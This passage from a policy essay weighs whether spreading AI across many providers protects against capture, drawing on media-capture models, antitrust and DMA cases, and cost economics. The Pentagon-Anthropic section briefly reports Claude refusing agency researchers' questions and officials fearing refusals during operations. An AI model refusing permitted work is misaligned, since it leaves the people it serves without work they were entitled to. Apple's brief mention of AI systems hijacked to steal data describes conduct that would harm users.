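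| Outlets | Cost of silencing all of them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 1.5 × £10m = £30m | The politician buys both |
| 6 | 6 × 1.5 × £10m = £90m | The politician buys none |

The change comes between three outlets, which cost £45 million, and four, which cost £60 million. Adding outlets gives protection only because each one is tempted to break ranks. If each had settled for *a*/*n*, the total would have been £15 million for any number of outlets, and adding more would have achieved nothing.

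Some evidence suggests that silencing the media is expensive. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, kept records of his bribes, and Besley and Prat note that he paid the media about a hundred times what he paid judges and politicians. They also compared 88 countries. In those where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 years in the others. They rightly warn against reading this as cause and effect, since a long-serving leader may have arranged the concentration.

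The transaction cost, τ, matters as much as the number of outlets. If τ falls from 1.5 to 0.5, silencing six outlets costs £30 million, the same as silencing two did before. Besley and Prat treat an outlet's independence as the difficulty of getting benefits to it, and expect owners with other businesses to be cheaper to influence. Fiat once controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and a government could please it by restricting imports of Asian cars. Such a favour may cost a politician less than it is worth to the owner. Several of the largest AI providers are in a similar position. Google has a search business to protect, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which launches rockets for the government.

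In another version of the model, outlets decide how much to spend on investigating. A few spend heavily and most spend little, so the politician needs to buy only the ones good enough to have found the story. For AI, this suggests counting capable providers rather than all providers. A dozen companies with old AI models would offer little protection if only two companies could build a frontier model.

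More outlets can even make capture cheaper. Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020), in *The Price of Silence*, changed two of the assumptions. In their model, many voters do not follow political news, so a politician can survive a story that only a few small outlets carry and does not have to silence every outlet. Any other outlet that publishes the story must share the audience with those already carrying it, which lowers the price of its silence. They also let profits rise faster than audience size, so outlets with small audiences earn very little. With both changes, the total cost of capture can fall towards zero as the number of outlets grows. Their example is Bulgaria, where most traditional media lose money and public institutions are the biggest advertisers.

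The leading AI companies are far from depending on a single customer, but a dispersal policy could put other companies in that position. If ministries had to buy from small providers, some of those providers might depend on one government contract and be very easy to influence.

### What the providers share

The Besley-Prat result assumes that each outlet can publish on its own. If all six instead rent computing from one cloud company that could take any of them offline, the politician needs to pay only that company. Even if the company could claim the full £10 million the story would bring in, buying its silence would cost £15 million rather than £90 million. Similarly, six providers that rely on two cloud companies are no harder to control than two providers.

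An app store undermines the result in a different way. The result assumes that an outlet gains the whole audience if it publishes a story the others suppress, but most of the audience can't reach the outlet if the store removes its app. Publishing is then worth very little to the outlet, so a small payment is enough to prevent it. A regulator may not need to pay anyone. If it can withdraw a licence worth more than the story, a threat is enough, and after it has punished one provider, the others may comply without being threatened.

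This kind of dependence is already common among companies that build on AI models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) report in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that nine in ten companies in one 2025 intake of the start-up programme Y Combinator were built around AI, nearly all of them on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In mid-2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to Windsurf, a coding tool company, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to supply a company that was joining a rival.

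OpenAI made a similar decision a year later, after SpaceX bought Cursor, another coding tool. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

Both are ordinary commercial decisions, not seizures of power, and neither would leave the customer without a model. Cursor lets its users choose among several. If the market had only one provider, the same decision could have closed the business, so the two cases support having more than one. But OpenAI and Anthropic had much the same motive, because the customer's owner, or likely owner, competed with them. Every rival of xAI has that motive towards Cursor, so a customer with three suppliers may lose more than one at once. Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to forbid unjust discrimination by model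 providers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the US military's use of Claude. According to Index.vn, a minor news site, a $200 million contract had made Anthropic the only provider of AI models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, relied on two separate laws to declare the company a supply-chain risk and bar its products from the department's contracts.

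A version of the power argument also supported the government. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. An army that depends on one company's model gives that company something like a veto, and a government can reasonably object to that.

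Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it. That works only if there are other suppliers, and there were. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The government blacklisted Anthropic anyway, so having alternatives did not keep it from using coercion.

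Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful under one law and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a second law, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis from mid-November, says Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

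The appeals ruling could affect every American provider. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government may now be able to use this law against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. While the ruling stands, more competition among these providers would not remove this shared point of control.

The dispute also shows a limit of the Besley-Prat result, which concerns an abuse that needs every outlet's cooperation. A government can hide a scandal only if all the outlets keep quiet, but if it wants AI for surveillance, it needs just one willing supplier. (The Pentagon's position was that existing law and military policy already covered Anthropic's two concerns.) Suppose each capable provider has an independent 70% chance of refusing such a request. Two providers would both refuse 49% of the time, and six would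 all refuse only about 12% of the time. Adding providers therefore makes it easier for a government to find one that will help, even though it also makes it harder to silence them all. People who mainly fear AI companies have more reason to favor dispersal than people who mainly fear their own government.

### Allied owners and a public alternative

Separate companies may also have owners who act together, which a regulator that counted providers would miss. If the six outlets in the example form three pairs, and each pair decides as one, silencing them all costs £45 million and the politician can afford it again. AI companies have many ties that could have this effect. Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic and rent it computing power, while Google also runs a competing assistant. Even without such ties, owners can support the same politician.

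If private rivals might act together anyway, one public project under strict rules could be safer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes part of this case, for a scenario in which the first project to build AGI improves it so quickly that nobody can catch up. A private project would by default build AI that obeys its chief executive or board, and companies, unlike elected governments, have no experience of governing political power. The note therefore favours a project run jointly by several democracies, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, since otherwise a country could gain control by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The members would have to renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years, as the founders of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation,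 did. The note is explicitly a work in progress, and claims only that this scenario makes these features more desirable.

Such a project would spread votes rather than providers, so it belongs with decentralised government of AI. Hadshar and Davidson asked the obvious question in 2024, which is what would stop the project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough. Constitutions hold because courts, officials and soldiers outside the leader's control enforce them. The Anthropic case is mildly discouraging about whether courts can do this. A California court had sided with Anthropic by May, but its final ruling that the blacklisting was unlawful came almost six months after the blacklisting began. The appeals court in Washington had earlier declined to step in during a war. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the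 judges were reluctant to override the department's judgment to spare one private company a financial loss.

But rivals are no better in the runaway scenario, because they can restrain the leader only until it pulls ahead. Much of this disagreement therefore depends on whether one developer is likely to do so. Competition gives some protection if the best few developers stay close together, even when nobody in charge is trustworthy. But if one is going to leap ahead, who governs it matters far more than how many developers are behind it.

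Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to combine the two. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with several companies that would adapt and sell them. Or, if projects stay separate, the law could require the leader to sell its rivals the trained parameters of any model built with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, to limit its lead. Under the sharing plan, the public could choose among sellers, but a single project would still make the underlying models, so the protection would last only as long as that project kept sharing. The compulsory sale would do more to keep rivals competitive, if someone could still enforce it against the leader.

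## The antitrust position: keep the market open, set no number of providers

Antitrust law, which forbids companies from colluding or abusing a dominant position, is the main tool governments already use against concentration in AI. It overlaps with dispersal but has a different aim. Antitrust authorities can stop a leading firm from shutting rivals out, for example by paying phone makers not to carry rival products, and they can block mergers that would harm competition. They cannot punish a firm just for being popular. If 90% of people chose one assistant because they liked it best, and nothing stopped them from leaving, an antitrust authority would have no case, but a supporter of dispersal would still want something done.

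Google is appealing an American ruling that it monopolised online search. It argues in its brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Enforcers answer that Google kept its position by other means.

The goal of antitrust is a contestable market, where rivals can enter, reach customers and displace the leader. Customers then decide how many firms survive, and an antitrust lawyer could be content with ten or only two.

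### Rules that apply before the harm

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that antitrust cases alone can keep AI markets open. A case deals with one firm's past conduct and takes years, by which time the firm's rivals may be gone. Companies that could bring their own suits often rely on the model or cloud of the firm they would sue. The US Supreme Court has also narrowed the doctrines that would help these companies most.

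Three of those doctrines matter for AI. Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out a rival. A plaintiff has to show that the firm could probably recover its losses later, which would be hard for a free assistant in a market this young. A price squeeze occurs when a firm charges its rivals a lot for something they need while selling its own finished product cheaply. In 2009 the Court rejected such a claim against AT&T, reasoning that a company with no duty to supply its rivals has no duty to supply them on fair terms. The essential-facilities doctrine would make a monopolist share something that its rivals need and cannot build, such as a frontier model. The Court declined to adopt it in 2004 and worried that forced sharing would give firms less reason to invest.

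Narechania and Sitaraman propose a wider antimonopoly programme, which sets no number of providers and applies most of its rules from the start. The clearest measure is structural separation, which bars a firm from combining certain businesses. A 1906 American law stopped railways from carrying the goods of companies they had a stake in, so that they had no reason to favour their own freight. A similar rule for cloud computing would stop Google from running both a cloud business and Gemini. A milder alternative is to let a firm keep both businesses but require it to serve every customer on equal terms, sometimes at prices a regulator sets. The programme also includes interoperability rules, publicly run services that compete with private ones, cooperatives, and subsidies that favour newcomers over the leading firms.

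Separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment. A regulator can see whether Google owns a cloud business, but would have to audit prices and speeds to learn whether Google was serving a rival badly. The rival might know but be afraid to complain about a supplier it depends on.

A narrower proposal from Ramzanali and Wheeler has the same weakness. They want model providers to give equal treatment to the companies that build applications on their models. Those companies paid over $37 billion for access in 2025, three times as much as the year before. A provider could still build its own applications, but it could not charge competing applications more, slow them down, cut them off for competing, or use their data to copy them. This would probably have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, and it would stop OpenAI from doing the same to Cursor. The rule would protect a variety of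 assistants and other products, but nearly all of them could still run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Narechania and Sitaraman share the pluralists' worry about influence over public debate. They suggest that competition could lead to less biased products because customers may prefer them. This seems most plausible for faults that customers dislike, such as a medical tool missing cancers. It seems less plausible for political slant, since many people will happily choose an assistant that agrees with them.

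They doubt that open-weight models will solve the problem, because anyone who runs one at scale still needs chips and cloud computing from a handful of firms. Writing in 2024, they also expected that open models might quickly fall behind the big companies' own. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made that look less likely, but their point about chips and cloud computing still stands.

### Five frontier labs and a White House objection

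Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, thinks antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI. He told an antitrust event in March 2026 that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He said that one lab's model overtakes another's on some benchmark every week, and that concentration does not seem to be a problem right now.

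He has a point about models, though "every week" is an exaggeration. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point between March 2024 and March 2025. A developer that can lose the lead so easily can't safely let its model get worse or much more expensive.

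ChatGPT has always been the leading assistant. It has been losing share, which suggests that rivals can win customers, but in October 2026 its website still had more than twice as many visits as Gemini's. Most people probably don't follow benchmarks, and the second-best model may be good enough for them.

Leapfrogging also shows only that the existing labs compete with each other, not that a sixth could join them. A newcomer would need chips and cloud computing, and both markets are more concentrated than the market for models. Narechania and Sitaraman cite 2023 estimates that Nvidia had 80–95% of the market for AI chips, and name Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the three dominant cloud companies. Baasch may still be right that American enforcers have little to do in the market for models today. But the five labs reach the public through phones, search engines and messaging apps that even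 fewer companies control, and the main cases so far have been about those.

### Android: eleven functions, five of them behind a certificate

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on gatekeepers, the large platforms that the European Commission has designated under it. The Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse first, so the DMA avoids part of the delay that Narechania and Sitaraman complain about. Chatbots are not a category of service under the Act, and Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI. However, Google is a gatekeeper for both Android and search, and the Commission has used both designations to apply the Act to AI.

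About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones, on which Google has kept many functions almost entirely for Gemini. For instance, users can't activate a rival assistant by saying its name or have it order food through another app. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission told Google to open these functions. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 functions, which fall into four groups.

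| Purpose | Open to any assistant the user installs | Google may require a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button; wake word | – |
| Knowing the context | Live input from microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on what the user is doing |
| Acting for the user | – | Tasks inside other apps; operating apps in a separate virtual window; changing phone settings |
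| Using the phone's computing power | Google's on-device models; the rival's own on-device models; running in the background | – |

Access is free and extends to Android phones from other manufacturers. Google cannot limit it to the assistant the user has set as the default. When Google adds something new to one of the 11 functions, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini.

The certificate is meant to show that an assistant meets standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent third parties will issue it. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027. By 1 May 2027 it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks. The functions must be ready with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

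Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary published six days after the decision, argues that the certificate gives Google back some of the control that the Commission meant to take away. The five functions that require it matter most to rivals, because an assistant that can't read a user's apps or act in them is a weak competitor to Gemini. Google approves the certifying bodies and can revoke certificates. It can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. Some of the criteria are vague, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which rivals benefit. The final decision also requires less public reporting than the April draft did, so rivals will find it harder to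 notice when Google doesn't comply.

This is a fair description of Google's incentives, but some kind of check is hard to avoid, because a malicious assistant with these permissions could read a user's messages and spend their money. Deciding who should run the check is harder, but a certifying body that Google neither approved nor could overrule would have been a safer choice.

The order opens a distribution channel but leaves the market for the underlying models as it is. Phone makers may still preinstall an assistant and make it the default. One provision might even concentrate the model market, because it will give rivals equal access to Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the phone. A company that uses it will be offering its own assistant partly on Google's model. Rivals can install their own models instead, but a small firm may well find Google's cheaper.

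### Google's search data

The second order of 16 July concerns how assistants find their sources. Google records what people search for, which results they see and which they click, and uses these records to improve its rankings. The DMA already required it to share such data with other search engines, but the Commission found that almost none had taken up Google's offer despite their interest, according to European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the Commission attributed this to restrictive licences and a lack of detail in the data.

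The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that, under the new order, AI chatbots with a search function also qualify to receive the same data that Google uses to improve its own search. Google will anonymise the data and charge a price set by a formula, and sharing must begin in January 2027. The safeguards described in Clubic's *Google conteste en justice deux ordres européens sur Android* include removing queries that contain rare terms or are unusually long, making locations less precise, and leaving out account details and individual search histories. Google will not share its ranking algorithm.

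The rare queries that Google removes with these filters are probably among those that small search engines most need, since those engines already see plenty of common ones. The filters also protect only the person who searched, not anyone they searched for. European Law Blog points out that a name in a query may still be personal data and so remain subject to the EU's general data protection law.

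The order could both help and hurt pluralism. It would help assistants find good pages without buying search results from Google, which would weaken Google's control over the sources they use. But assistants that all learn from Google's rankings and its users' clicks may cite the same pages. Nobody can measure that effect until Google starts sharing the data.

Google appealed against both orders on 28 September. Its senior director of competition, Oliver Bethell, says the orders will force it to share people's private searches without enough anonymisation and will weaken Android's security, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. The appeals do not automatically suspend the orders. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google has asked the court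 to suspend the search-data order while the appeal is pending.

The EU courts have never suspended an obligation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). They rejected a request from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to suspend its designation as a gatekeeper. The law firm Macfarlanes considers Google's request stronger in some ways, because it is narrower and Google could not take back the data it had shared if it later won. Google must still show that the harm would be serious and irreparable, and the court will weigh that harm against the public interest in enforcing the Act. In similar cases the court ruled within about three months, which would mean a decision around the end of 2026.

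The Commission cannot impose fines in proceedings of this kind, which only specify what a gatekeeper must do. It can fine Google in a separate case if Google doesn't comply. In July it fined Google €890 million in two other DMA cases.

### WhatsApp: from ban to free access

The WhatsApp case falls under ordinary antitrust law, so here the Commission does have to show that a dominant company abused its position. People used to be able to message ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity on WhatsApp, through a service that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, sells to businesses for contacting customers. According to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*, Meta changed the service's terms on 15 October 2025 to exclude companies whose main product on WhatsApp was AI. The ban applied to new providers at once and to existing ones from 15 January 2026.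 A shop could still use another company's model to answer its customers. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app, and users in Türkiye could not remove its icon.

The Italian competition authority investigated first, and the Commission later opened its own case. Meta replaced the ban with fees. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to give rivals free access to WhatsApp within five working days while the investigation continued, or risk a fine of up to 10% of its turnover. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) describes this as the first such interim order since 2019. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" that made it subsidise its rivals, and said it would appeal.

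In its full decision, which has since been published, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that AI companies did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta must return to its earlier terms, including free service messages, for up to three years. Stan (2026) notes in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days* that the investigation itself has no deadline. Türkiye's competition board has issued a similar order, barring Meta from setting conditions that make access unviable in practice.

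Meta's complaint about subsidy has some merit, since its rivals will use a network that Meta built and runs. But Meta itself offered these terms until it changed them, and it had given some AI companies technical help to build on WhatsApp.

Like the Android order, this one opens a distribution channel without changing the models behind the assistants. The channel still favors Meta AI, which is in WhatsApp's search bar and group chats, while someone who wants ChatGPT has to know it is on WhatsApp and look for it.

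### Gemini and the American search case

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. By the time he decided on remedies in September 2025, chatbots had become possible competitors to search engines, and he applied some of the remedies to them. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its chatbot, Gemini. It may still pay to have Gemini or its search engine set as the default, though a later order limits such contracts to a year. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors and let them show its results. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

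The ban on exclusive deals opens the distribution channel, at least to assistants whose developers can persuade a phone maker to carry them. The data and syndication remedies target the sources layer, but they have been slow to take effect. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, nearly a year after his final orders, Mehta expressed concern that the preparations were still dragging on (Koenig 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

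AI companies may not get everything they want from syndication either. Koenig (2026) reports in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that in November the technical committee overseeing these remedies told the judge that Google could supply results to generative AI companies while blocking "grounding". Grounding means giving a model search results to base its answer on. If the judge adopts that limit, a chatbot could presumably show Google's links beside its answer but not use them to write it.

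Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Without a ban, they say, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that its opponents are attacking a position it earned. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

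The argument over defaults matters for Gemini because a phone maker can install several assistants and still set the phone to open Gemini when the owner presses the assistant button. As long as Google can pay to be the default, the remedies ensure only that rivals can be installed on the phone.

These orders do little for the publishers whose pages the answers come from, but a Turkish case does more. On 8 October 2026 Türkiye's competition board imposed interim measures on how Google uses news publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to BASEAK's *When Search Becomes The Answer* (2026). Google did not offer publishers a way to opt out until six and a half months after launching the services there. The board did not accept that publishers that stayed in had freely chosen to. Publishers depend heavily on traffic from Google's search engine, and they worried about opting out even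 though Google had assured them that it would not affect their ordinary rankings. If such measures help newspapers survive, assistants, whoever owns them, will have more independent reporting to draw on.

### What a pluralist cannot get from antitrust

OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to benefit from the EU and American orders that restrain Google and Meta. ChatGPT, already the most used assistant, would gain better access to Android, a way back into WhatsApp, and a share of Google's search data.

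So these cases could make the market for assistants more concentrated. The HHI is about 3,970 on Momentic's worldwide count of web visits. If open access moved five percentage points of share from Gemini to ChatGPT, the index would rise to about 4,340, but if the same share went to Claude, it would fall to about 3,890. An antitrust authority would be satisfied with either result, as long as users chose freely.

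A pluralist still has reason to support the cases, because they guard against the danger that Google and Meta will use their hold on phones, search and messaging to take over the market for assistants as well. But the cases don't prevent another company from dominating that market through fair competition.

Merger control comes closer to what pluralists want because it can keep two independent providers from becoming one. But competition authorities judge a merger by its effect on competition rather than on plurality, so Fox's bid for Sky could satisfy the European Commission and still raise concerns in Britain's media review.

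An open market also offers little reassurance to pluralists who worry about subtle slant, because it disciplines providers only for faults that customers notice. People can leave an assistant that becomes slow or expensive, but most probably won't notice if it starts to describe one side of a dispute a little more kindly, given how badly people spotted even false claims in the persuasion experiments.

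Enforcement is also slow. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, and six years later Google's search data had still not reached its rivals. The WhatsApp order was much quicker, but it still came almost five months after the ban took effect for existing providers. The DMA sets its duties in advance, yet the Android functions will arrive more than three years after Google had to start complying in March 2024.

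Faster enforcement would open channels sooner, but it would not guarantee that people used them. A pluralist who wants several providers to have a real audience, whatever customers prefer, needs another kind of rule, such as requiring public bodies to buy from more than one provider. Someone then has to pay for providers that the market would not have kept.

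## The economic case against requiring many providers

A rule that keeps several AI providers in business costs money, and its economic critics say most of that money would pay for duplicated work. Each provider would train its own frontier model, at great expense, to offer the public a product much like the others. These critics do not necessarily favor monopolies. They would let customers decide how many providers survive and, if very few did, regulate those few.

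### Why one provider costs less than four

Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that a developer has to pay for computing power, data and skilled staff before a model can answer any questions. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at over $100 million. Each answer then costs very little, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users grows, which economists call economies of scale.

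Economies of scope also favour fewer providers. The same model can plan a holiday or find errors in computer code, so one company can serve travellers and programmers more cheaply than two companies with a model each. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023 for a similar reason, mainly to stop them duplicating each other's efforts.

Frontier models would cost least to produce if a single company made them all. Vipra and Korinek don't recommend this, because that company would have great market power. They want authorities to keep the market open to challengers and to regulate the leading developers somewhat like water or electricity companies, with rules on price, quality and equal access.

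An invented example shows what duplication could cost. Suppose that developing and updating a frontier model costs $5 billion a year, and that a billion people use AI assistants. With one provider, the fixed cost is $5 per user a year. Each additional provider adds another $5 because it has to develop its own model, so four providers cost $20 per user. The comparison leaves out the cost of answering questions, which is about the same however many providers share the work. Having four providers is then worth the extra cost only if the lower prices or better products that competition brings are worth more than $15 a year to each user.

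A lower price doesn't benefit society in quite the same way as a better product, though. If a lone provider charged $30 and four rivals charged $20, each user would save $10. That saving would come out of the lone provider's profit, so users would be better off even though it is less than $15. But the industry would still be spending $15 billion a year more than before. For society as a whole to benefit, competition would have to bring other gains, such as a better assistant or new users who could not afford the old price.

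Providers are also rarely equal in size. If the four have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the billion users, the fixed cost is about $8 per user for the largest and $50 for each of the two smallest. If all four charged just enough to cover the largest provider's fixed cost, the other three would together lose about $11.7 billion a year. Unless someone covered that loss, they would have to charge much more than the largest provider or settle for a cheaper model.

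How much this matters depends on the cost of answering questions, which Vipra and Korinek admit is harder to analyse. If a year of answers costs $1 per user, going from one provider to four raises the total from $6 to $21. If it costs $100, the total rises from $105 to $120, or only 14%. The increase is $15 in both cases, but four providers could survive fairly easily in the second market.

### Concentration at the frontier, three years on

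Vipra and Korinek expected one company, or a small number, to make the most advanced models, with much more competition among weaker ones. Their prediction of a small number has held up well. In 2023 they named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as leading makers of the most capable models. In October 2026 those three companies' assistants received 93% of worldwide visits to the seven assistants Momentic counted.

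A single producer looks less likely than it did when the paper appeared. A White House official counts at least five frontier labs in the United States, and xAI, which had not released a model then, ranked first in Chatbot Arena within 18 months. Its rise shows that a late entrant could still reach the frontier. Other newcomers may not be able to do the same, since few have an owner as rich as Elon Musk.

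*Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), gives some reasons why one firm may not take over the market. Unlike a social network, an assistant does not become much more useful to each person as more people use it. Investors keep funding new AI companies, and AI services increasingly specialise in different uses. ICLE concludes that regulators who step in too early could distort a market that is still changing.

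The same facts weaken the cost argument against dispersal. If five companies choose to pay for their own frontier models anyway, a rule requiring five providers adds no duplication. A rule requiring eight would add the cost of three more models, or $15 billion a year in the example. Measures that only remove barriers to entry don't oblige anyone to pay for an extra model.

The number of providers the market supports may fall. Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that companies were offering chatbots below cost to win users. If investors stop covering these losses, some labs may close or merge, and requiring many providers, which seems free today, would become expensive.

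### Research budgets, second contracts and paperwork

Splitting the market among many providers leaves each with less money for research. Suppose a billion users each bring in $30 a year. A lone provider would have $30 billion and could attempt a $10 billion training run. Four equal providers would have the same combined revenue, but each would have only $7.5 billion and could not attempt that run. If larger training runs keep producing better models, a strict cap on market share could leave everyone using worse ones.

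Buyers face some duplicated costs too. A hospital with two AI suppliers must test both models on its work, connect both to its software and train staff on both. Vipra and Korinek warn that businesses may depend so closely on one model that it is unclear how easily they could switch to another. Such dependence makes a second supplier expensive at first, but it is also a reason to want one, because a hospital that has already connected both can move quickly if one fails or raises its price.

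Rules meant to help small providers may hurt them. Vipra and Korinek note that complying with regulation is largely a fixed cost, which big companies can afford more easily. An audit that costs $20 million a year comes to about 3 cents per user for a provider with 600 million users, but $4 per user for one with 5 million. Vipra and Korinek mention analysts who think the EU's data protection law helped large technology companies in this way, but offer no measurements. A dispersal law could avoid much of the problem by exempting small providers, as the DMA does by placing its duties only on gatekeepers.

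### Apple's new Siri stays out of the EU

Requiring a company to share its phone's functions can also lead it to withhold its product. On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and announced that it would not be available in the EU on iPhones, iPads or the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone. It would still be available there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

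According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the Commission reads the DMA as requiring Apple to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their other apps as soon as Siri AI launches. Apple notes that researchers have already shown how attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple says it designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could use the same features safely. It offered to launch Siri AI and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. By Apple's account, the Commission rejected this and every other proposal Apple made.

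The Commission blames Apple for the delay. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only" and said that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from introducing new products, according to the Associated Press's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a solution that complied, and that no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users during that time. In PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple's Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*, he adds that Apple was unable to develop a way of giving rivals access that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

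Both sides agree that Apple wanted about 18 months to sell Siri AI before rivals had full access. Regnier is right that the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, but it makes a launch more expensive because Apple must first build equal access for its competitors and make it secure. Apple also has a commercial reason to dislike that condition, so security is probably not its only motive, even if its security argument is sound.

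Siri AI launched outside the EU in September, including in the UK, where the DMA does not apply, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. In October, Heute's *Apple-KI* reported that Mark Gurman of Bloomberg considered the end of March 2027 the best case for an EU launch. Late in the year, when Apple announced deals with news publishers for Siri AI, it had still given no EU launch date, according to Fakti.bg's *Apple includes news media in Siri AI responses*. Apple has opened Siri AI to all app developers, but *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* points out that this connects other apps to Apple's assistant and does not help rival assistants on the iPhone.

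The loss to Europeans is real but limited. They can still install ChatGPT or Claude on an iPhone, though without Siri AI's deep access to the phone. Many would have had to wait for Siri AI anyway, because it does not yet support German or Italian. But Apple said in 2025 that the DMA had already made it postpone several other features in the EU, including live translation through its AirPods earphones.

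Accepting Apple's plan would have given EU users Siri AI sooner, but many might have settled into using it before its rivals had the same access. A shorter head start, with a fixed end date and heavy fines for missing it, might have been a better compromise. On Android, Gemini remains available while Google prepares equal access for rivals, although Gemini was already on the market when the Commission gave its order.

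### What the US Air Force got from a second engine

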